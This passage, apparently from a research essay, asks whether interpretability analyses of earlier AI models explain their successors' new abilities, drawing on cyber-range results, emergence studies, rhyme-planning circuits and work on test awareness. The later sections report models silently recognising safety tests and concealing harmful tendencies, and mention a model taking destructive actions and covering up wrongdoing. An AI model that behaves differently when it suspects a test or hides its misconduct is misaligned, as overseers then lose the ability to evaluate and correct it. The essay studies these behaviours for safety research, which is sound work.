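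AISI has since built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test conditions helped the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let them reach internal services directly. These conditions matter more for judging the danger to real networks than for comparing the models.

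The argument about successors holds only if new abilities rest on mechanisms that the predecessor lacked. Each of these gains looks like a new ability, but the scores measure only what a model did, so they can't show whether the mechanism behind it is new.

### One model, three times the score

A score can rise a lot without any change to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize's standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

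The weights were the same in both runs, so the model had gained no new circuits. ARC Prize later saw a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra, whose best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's features for managing its memory. Someone who compared only the standard scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra might have looked in Astra for mechanisms that Sol already had.

People disagree about which setup is fair. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects software designed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction also helps show where an ability comes from. The Decoder reports that Duke University researchers wrote custom software that took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game they knew, but with the same approach the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar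 one. Much of the ability in that case came from the people who wrote the software. OpenAI's settings contained no knowledge of the games, so the extra ability must have come from the model.

The settings don't explain the whole rise, because GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both had them. Training on similar puzzles might explain some of the rest. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show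 which data Anthropic used.

If Ning is right, the model may have gained specific knowledge about puzzle games rather than a general new way of reasoning. Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before and which could be a sign of a broader change. But earlier models could already write equations, so perhaps only the tendency to use them in a game was new.

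### How a small improvement becomes a first success

Suppose the 32 steps of AISI's first network are independent and equally hard, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 98% per step, it succeeds about 52% of the time (0.98³²). The improvement might come simply from using its old mechanisms more reliably.

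AISI's results allow a rough check of this explanation. On the same assumptions, Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 completed steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Claude Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 97.6%. Mythos Preview would then have made about half as many errors per step. These rates predict a complete takeover in 22% of attempts for Opus 4.6 and 46% for Mythos Preview. The actual results, 0 of 10 and 3 of 10, were both lower than predicted, but ten attempts are too few to reject the explanation, since a model with a 22% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 8% of the time.

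So the first complete takeover could have happened with or without a new mechanism. The averages would look much the same if Opus 4.6 usually got stuck at one hard step in the middle and Mythos Preview had a new skill that sometimes got it past that step.

The simple calculation also greatly underestimates a model that can recover from mistakes. If the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices every failure and retries once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. A single change, checking whether the last step worked, would have improved every part of the attack without adding any new hacking skills for an analyst to find.

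Greater reliability is a less convincing explanation for Zero Energy. An attack on that network has no fixed number of steps, but suppose it also takes 32 steps. To have even odds of winning 11 runs out of 11, a model must succeed in about 94% of runs, and so fail at only about 0.2% of steps. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs fails at about 9% of steps. If GPT-5.6 Sol was that reliable, GPT-6 Astra would have had to cut the error rate more than fortyfold. It seems more likely that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked something the attack needed.

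AISI's observations support this. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, and none of AISI's earlier networks had led models to behave like this. It is impossible to tell from the behaviour whether it came from new circuits or from new combinations of old ones.

Capabilities can also jump between releases. In AISI's tests, a later checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. A developer may therefore be relying on an analysis of a predecessor even when the model's name hasn't changed.

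### Does the choice of metric create sudden gains?

Researchers have argued about similar arithmetic since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. One of the paper's examples was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply.

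Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring may have created many of these jumps. A typical arithmetic test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability *p*, the score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

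"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability come from the choice of metric. When GPT-3's arithmetic was scored again with partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, the smaller models' accuracy proved to be low but above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. The paper also produced sudden apparent abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

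The ARC-AGI-3 metric also penalizes extra actions heavily. According to The Decoder, each level's score is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared, with a maximum of 1. Suppose a human needs 20 actions. A model that needs 200 scores 1%. If its successors need 100, 50 and 25, they score 4%, 16% and 64%. Each model is only twice as efficient as the one before, but the scores look a lot like the records of 2026.

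However, Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had completed before, so the real models did not improve only by completing the same games in fewer moves. ARC Prize describes the behaviour of leading models as closer to all or nothing. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The squared formula probably exaggerated the jump, but how often models understood the games also changed.

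In an essay replying to Schaeffer and colleagues, Wei argued that partial credit can fail to measure what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use even though it is close. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold. The threshold remained with smoother metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that many reported jumps might be products of the analysis, not that real jumps were impossible.

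This dispute is about the shape of a performance curve, which is weak evidence about mechanisms. A new circuit could form slowly and produce a gradual improvement, and an old one could become slightly more reliable and produce a sudden jump. Researchers have to examine a model's internals while it improves to distinguish these cases.

### Gains that did come with a new circuit

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suspected that induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, are behind much of its in-context learning (its ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones). Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measures in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th.

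"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there.

Induction heads forming at the same time as the jump in in-context learning is weak evidence that they cause it, so the team also experimented on the models directly. An ordinary induction head needs a head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models can't have one, and they showed no jump. When the team changed the design so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models showed the jump too. Removing the heads from small models also removed much of their in-context learning. For the large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, and the heads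 there may do other things as well.

This is a good example of an ability that came with a new circuit, though part of the circuit may already have been in place. The head in the earlier layer attends to the preceding token, and in the larger Pythia model that Ge and colleagues followed, previous-token features mostly formed before the induction features. Someone who analysed the model just before the jump could have understood one of the circuit's two main parts without seeing what circuit it would join.

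Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed a new mechanism in more detail in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer model to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model saw 30% of all possible sums during training. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Much later it suddenly began to get the unseen sums right, a pattern called grokking.

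The team reverse engineered the finished model and found that it treats numbers as angles. For a number *a*, it represents cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For each possible answer *c*, the model then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. It does this for several values of *w* and adds up the results. Wrong answers that score well for one value of *w* score badly for others, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

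Because the team knew the algorithm, they could measure how far it had developed at any point in training. They tested how well the model did when they kept only the parts of its output that belonged to the algorithm, and how much worse it did on the sums it had seen when they removed those parts. Memorisation was largely complete after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Over roughly the next 8,000 passes, both measures showed the algorithm forming, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance jumped only afterwards, as training removed what the model had memorised.

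The new ability therefore did rest on a new mechanism, but most of that mechanism formed before the ability appeared. If a developer had released the model just before the jump and again just after it, tests would have shown a new ability in the successor. The argument would have implied that the mechanism was new there too, but most of it was already in the predecessor. Analyzing the predecessor could in principle have warned of the ability thousands of passes ahead.

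In practice it would have been difficult, because the team designed its measures after reverse engineering the finished model. Before the jump, nobody would have known which parts of the output to keep. The early signs might have looked like noise or another unexplained part of the model.

Something similar happens in models of real language. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) followed the training of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. At one point, some of its attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model's scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. When the researchers discouraged this kind of attention during training, the model did not develop the same grammatical ability.

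In all three cases, though, the model was near the start of its training or had only one small task to learn, so it had few mechanisms to reuse. A commercial successor may start with a great many, particularly when the developer makes it by training the predecessor further.

### What does training after pretraining add?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text. Many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming came from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of what pretraining built, an analysis of the pretrained model should remain useful afterwards.

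The most direct evidence for reuse comes from fine-tuning on written examples. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of boxes and their contents, then asked about one box. The original model, Llama-7B, was right 66% of the time, while Goat, a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, was right 82%.

The team found the circuit for this task in the original model, a set of attention heads that computes the position of the correct box in the list and then retrieves the object. When they disabled everything except these heads in the fine-tuned model, Goat, it was still right 73% of the time. The old circuit accounted for nearly nine-tenths of Goat's performance, and it did better than it had in the original model. Copying the activity of particular heads from Goat into the original model showed that most of the gain came from heads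 that handled position information better than before.

Here an old mechanism became more reliable, and the earlier analysis still explained most of the improved ability. This is a very clear case against the argument, but the conditions favoured the earlier analysis, because the original model could already do the task fairly well and the extra training was small. The difference between 73% and 82% also shows that the fine-tuned model used some heads outside the old circuit.

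Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one was right, a measure called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

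In an invented example, a model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 1% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only one. The measure can therefore show that training narrowed what a model could do, even though it made the model more reliable.

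Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. To check whether the original models were guessing, the team read some of their solutions to hard mathematics problems and found valid reasoning. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve, which suggests the limit came from reinforcement learning and not from the size of the models.

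These findings fit the idea that training makes old mechanisms more reliable, but the team inferred this from the models' answers and did not examine their circuits. Whether an ability is "within reach" also matters less in practice for long tasks than for short ones. A model that gets each of 32 steps right half the time would complete all 32 about once in four billion attempts. In practice, nobody would have seen that ability or been harmed by it, even if one could say it was there all along.

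Two replies dispute the finding itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that original models often reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When the researchers counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept its lead on hard mathematics problems even with many attempts. They used another language model to check the reasoning, so their result depends on how well that model recognises mistakes.

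Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original model was already strong, training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve and sometimes narrowed it, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

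The two sets of results are compatible if reinforcement learning first makes familiar solutions more reliable and only later, with harder and more varied problems, produces unfamiliar ones. An analysis of the original model would then be harder to reuse after extensive training. Developers almost certainly use far more reinforcement learning on a model such as GPT-6 Astra than any of these experiments did, so the results that favour reuse may come from the amounts of training at which reuse is most likely to work.

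### Old skills with new timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary pretrained models (base models) with "thinking models", which write out long reasoning before they answer. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences of this reasoning into types, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each type, they found a steering direction that made a base model write sentences of that kind.

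They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution and the thinking model's activity determined which direction to add and when. They left the base model's weights unchanged and steered it on only about 12% of tokens. On two sets of mathematics problems, the hybrid closed up to 91% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model.

If this is right, the thinking models mostly learned when to use skills that the base models already had. An analysis of the base model would explain how each skill works but not what triggers it. The gain would then be a recombination, because the new part is the connection between a situation and a skill.

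The 91% figure may overstate the effect, because it is the best result among several pairs of models. The thinking model also supplied all the timing, which may be the hardest part. And some of the thinking models had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a new connection. It studies backtracking, in which a model stops, says something like "wait", and tries another approach. The team found a direction in the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. Adding this direction to a version of the model that had learned to reason made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not.

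The direction therefore existed before the extra training but did not have this effect. A researcher could have found it in the base model, labelled it accurately from the texts that activated it, and steered with it without seeing any backtracking. The label might still be true of the successor, but the conclusion that the direction has nothing to do with backtracking would be false. Safety claims usually depend on conclusions about what a direction does.

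### Knowing the parts and predicting what they will do together

If new abilities are often recombinations, the value of earlier work depends on whether someone who understands the parts can explain what they do together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related question in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They made up functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not have encountered them before. They taught the model what each function does, then hid the definitions and asked it to apply one function to the result of another.

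The model knew every function but could not combine them well, and more reinforcement learning on single functions helped little. When the training problems included combinations of two functions, the model learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including those of three or more functions. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same kinds of problem did not have this effect.

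The skill also carried over to a different task, reaching a target number by combining other numbers, but only if the model already knew that task's basic operations. So the model seems to have learned something general about combining, separate from the functions themselves.

Yuan and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable. On long combinations, the trained model still did better when both models had many attempts. They suggest that earlier studies missed this because the problems in those studies provided little incentive to learn new combinations.

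The experiment supports recombination, though the general habit of working through the functions in order may be new. The model already had the functions themselves. The habit could be a new circuit or an existing one that training made the model use here, and the team's study of the model's answers and written reasoning doesn't settle which. The functions are simple and cleanly separated, unlike most skills in a language model.

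Someone who had fully reverse engineered the model after it learned the single functions would understand each step of its later solutions. Their earlier work would explain a good share of the new part (c_new) in the formula for risk-weighted coverage. But they would have had little basis for predicting that the model was about to learn to combine the functions. The model had already learned every function it needed and still mostly failed to combine them, and the choice of training problems changed this.

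The same is true of a skill such as attacking networks. A predecessor might be able to scan a network, write a small program, and read an error message. An analyst who understood the mechanisms behind all three could probably follow a successor's attack step by step. But to predict the attack, the analyst would also need to know which combinations of these abilities the developer's training had rewarded, and the predecessor's weights don't contain that information.

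## What did earlier analysis say about planning and situational knowledge?

People who worry about successor models often expect them to plan further ahead and to know more about their own situation, such as whether a conversation is a test. Researchers have looked for both abilities inside several models. For each ability, we can ask whether anyone had described it in an earlier model and how much that description helped researchers understand the next one.

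### How Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares a rhyme

A model that writes one token at a time could rhyme by improvising, writing most of a line without a target word and picking a suitable one at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model had planned the rhyme rather than improvised it. Some of the important features were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. On that token, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

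To test this, the team steered the model away from "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green", using a feature from another poem. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

The target word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit".

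The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their dictionary may have lacked features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan.

The "green" feature responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings. It is an ordinary word feature that serves as a plan when active at the newline. Someone with a good dictionary for an earlier model could have found such a feature and labelled it correctly without learning anything about planning. The backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B similarly existed before the model used it to backtrack. In both cases the new part seems to be a connection, so planning looks more like a recombination of existing features than a wholly new set.

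Earlier work had given some reason to look for planning. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), for example, mentions evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. But Lindsey and colleagues expected the model not to plan its rhymes. They found the plan because their graph included every important feature, not just those they had thought to test for. An old probe for rhyming sounds would not have revealed that the model had already chosen a word.

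### Smaller models can have part of the mechanism

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who had worked on the Claude study, then looked for planning in open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must internally represent a future word, and that representation must cause it to write the word (forward planning). The representation must also cause the model to write something earlier that prepares for the word (backward planning).

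The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the example meets the condition only if the "Austin" representation helps produce "is". Otherwise, the model has only computed the answer early.

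One test of planning uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". The test covered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five got "a" right at least 80% of the time, which is easy because "a" is far more common. Only the largest did as well on "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and the ones in between improved steadily with size.

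The circuits showed why. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights had the same kind of features, but far fewer were active when the model got "an" wrong than when it got it right. When Hanna and Ameisen made these features five times as strong in the failed cases, the models did much better.

They also checked whether the effect occurs only because the direction for "accountant" resembles the direction for "an". When they froze all the other features and repeated the intervention, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features.

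This is one of the few studies of a mechanism in models that mostly fail at the task, and it counts against the argument about successors. If the model with 4 billion weights were the predecessor and the one with 14 billion the successor, tests would suggest that the successor had a new ability, even though much of the mechanism would already have been in the predecessor, where the same kind of analysis could have found it. However, the researchers were looking for planning when they found these features. An analyst who wasn't looking for it might have thought a weak link from "accountant" to "an" was unimportant in a model that nearly always writes "a".

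### The rhyme plan in other models

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the couplet experiment, using the attribution-graph method that Ameisen and colleagues had developed for Claude. The largest Qwen3 model they examined rhymed about 60% of the time, but with a different mechanism from Claude's. It began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" activated and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brought the rhyming sound forward, and the model then chose a word with that sound. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find something close to this in Claude.

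To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The rest of the line also changed, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. They conclude that even the largest of these models rarely plans far ahead in couplets.

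Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?* (2026), which studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They built steering directions by subtracting a model's average activity on lines with one rhyme from its average activity on lines with another. In one example, a Gemma 2 model without steering followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

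To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the model to fill in the missing word. If the model still tends to choose a word with the intended rhyme, the rest of the second line must have led towards it. All the models did this more often than chance. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models with as few as 1 billion weights.

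The two results may be less opposed than they seem. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, but a model could decide on that phrase in the middle of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward, which usually matter only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Perhaps many models plan a few words ahead, but far fewer plan a whole line before writing it.

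Where researchers steer also matters. All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but an improvising model would too. If researchers change the model's representation at "wing" to resemble "night", the model can attend back to it at the end of the second line and rhyme with "night". Steering at the newline better tests whether the model has stored a plan there, as Claude does. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed a pronounced effect at the newline.

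Ma and Rui tested this more directly on 14 models. They ran each model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They then copied the activity at a single token from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". Across five such pairs of lines, copying the activity in every layer changed the rhyme this often:

| Model | Activity copied at the last word | Activity copied at the newline |
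|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B exceeded 7% at the newline. In that model, the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. The near-zero results in the other models show that whatever they store at the newline is too weak to override the last word. These results do not completely rule out a plan at the newline, because the unchanged last word still supplies the old rhyme.

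Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B. Within the Gemma family, Gemma 2 9B has a plan at the newline, but Gemma 3 12B, which is newer and larger, shows no sign of one, so the finding did not carry over from the older model to the newer one.

Ma and Rui found another problem with reusing probes. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the newline. In all three families, the probes' advantage at the newline over the next token grew with model size and was clearly above zero in the largest model. So the largest Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the newline but didn't use it there. A developer who reused such a probe on a successor could find the information again and wrongly conclude that the successor plans in the same way.

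The Claude finding was most useful as a hypothesis. Other researchers learned from it that models might choose a rhyme early and that the newline was a good place to look. Two of the three teams could then use probes, steering and copied activity, which require much less work than a replacement model. The algorithm recurred only in part, and each team had to locate the components again.

Other findings about Claude have carried over better to other models. Hanna and Ameisen report that the circuit for questions like the one about Dallas looks similar in Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model. Both models have this common skill, so the contrast with rhyme planning is what we would expect if the argument about successors is right, although two examples are not much evidence.

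These studies all concern planning a word or a line of text, not a long task such as attacking a network. Hanna and Ameisen could not study harder planning because the models they could analyse struggle with it. They also suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake. If they are right, newer models trained with more reinforcement learning may plan in ways that no one would have expected from these smaller models.

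### Reading words that the model does not write

Situational knowledge is harder to study than a rhyme because researchers have no single word to trace back from. A model that recognises a test may never mention it, and may behave better than it would in real use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that can reveal some of this unspoken knowledge, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

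The tool estimates which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. Take the activity *h* at some layer ℓ while the model processes a token. A small change in *h* changes the activity in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is a matrix called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many tokens in 1,000 texts gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer. The scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are then

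scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

Here *J*ₗ is the matrix for layer ℓ, and *W* is the model's own matrix for turning its final activity into scores for tokens. The norm function rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher reads the words with the highest probabilities.

In a single text, an internal state might promote the word "seven" only because of how that sentence happens to continue. Averaging over many texts picks out states that would generally prepare the model to produce text about seven.

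When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it answered with only the count. The lens also listed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens listed words for a bug in some code and for a suspicious instruction hidden in search results.

Researchers must recalculate this tool's matrix for a successor model, but the tool avoids some of the trouble with moving dictionaries between models. Every direction it finds comes with a word from the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't have to label thousands of latents or check whether the old labels still fit. Unlike a probe, it also doesn't require them to choose a concept in advance, although they still have to notice when a word on the list is important.

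### Test awareness in successive Claude models

In safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as recognition of a test. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it otherwise concealed. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it doesn't cleanly measure how the model would behave in real use, because removing "fictional" may also change how it understands a story or role-play.

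They also compared a model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. This is the closest thing here to comparing a predecessor with a successor made from the same weights. Before that training, the model already had a set of representations that it could report and reason with. Afterwards, these included the assistant's reactions to a message, such as concern about safety, while the model was still reading it. They also included signs that the model was monitoring its own behaviour, such as "fictional" appearing when it played a character other than Claude.

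An analysis of the earlier version would therefore have revealed the format of these representations but not this content, which is the important part for someone interested in situational knowledge. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment, make a similar distinction in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They write that the workspace already existed in the original model but did not seem to include self-monitoring.

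Anthropic has also studied test awareness in its newer models and reports on this in system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity. The researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of test awareness and reran several kinds of test, including those for deception, flattery and harmful behaviour when the model acts on its own. They also estimated how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

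Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported the same kinds of measurement and intervention on that model. The researchers also looked for unspoken awareness of the grader, the system that scores a model's answers in training, and monitored internal activity in many training records.

Anthropic reused the hypothesis that a model may silently recognise a test, along with a way of checking whether this affects its behaviour. It still needed new measurements for each model and did not rely on one model's results to describe the next. This is a sensible use of earlier work, because test awareness can depend on the content of a model's training as well as on its general ability.

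For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the internal representations behind destructive actions and some cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. The researchers again started from behaviours they had already identified as worrying, so their analysis would not have covered an unfamiliar problem.

The Jacobian lens depends less on such a list, but it covers only part of the model. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the representations it finds account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. The basic version also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. If a successor identified tests from a combination of clues with no common name, the lens might show nothing a researcher would recognise.

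### Can a model report its own reasoning?

Researchers cannot rely on asking a successor model about its new abilities, because models can describe their own computation inaccurately. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. But it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, so when they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

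Later work suggests that models can report some of their internal states much better than others. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked about the language, the model answered "French" and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The altered representation controlled its explicit answers, while a separate, more automatic process controlled the language it wrote in.

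The model's report was thus accurate about the altered representation but wrong about the process that determined its words. Dehaene and Naccache connect this to the addition example and suggest that models, like people, may have access to only some of their own processing. They add that nobody has documented this well enough yet.

The division could matter a great deal for successor models, because further training might turn recognition of a test from something a model represents explicitly and can report into an automatic response to certain clues. Questioning the model or using the Jacobian lens would then be unlikely to reveal it. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the Spanish example shows that information can affect behaviour by a route the lens does not cover.

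In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda replicated some of the results on a non-Anthropic model with public weights. This makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it does not show that a later Claude model has the same representations for recognising a test.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict the effect of new training, which few other findings about successors allow. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it to say something in one situation should change how it reasons in a related one. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing those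 representations undid most of the improvement.

Here, understanding the earlier model helped researchers predict something about a version that did not yet exist. But they had designed the training themselves and knew which change to look for. It would be much harder to predict the side effects of a developer's ordinary training, which has thousands of tasks and no single intended change.

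## Is the danger concentrated in what is new?

A successor's new abilities may come with new mechanisms that earlier reverse engineering doesn't explain, but this gap matters for safety only if much of the danger also comes from those abilities. The companies that build the models seem to expect that it will, because some of their strictest safety rules apply only once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

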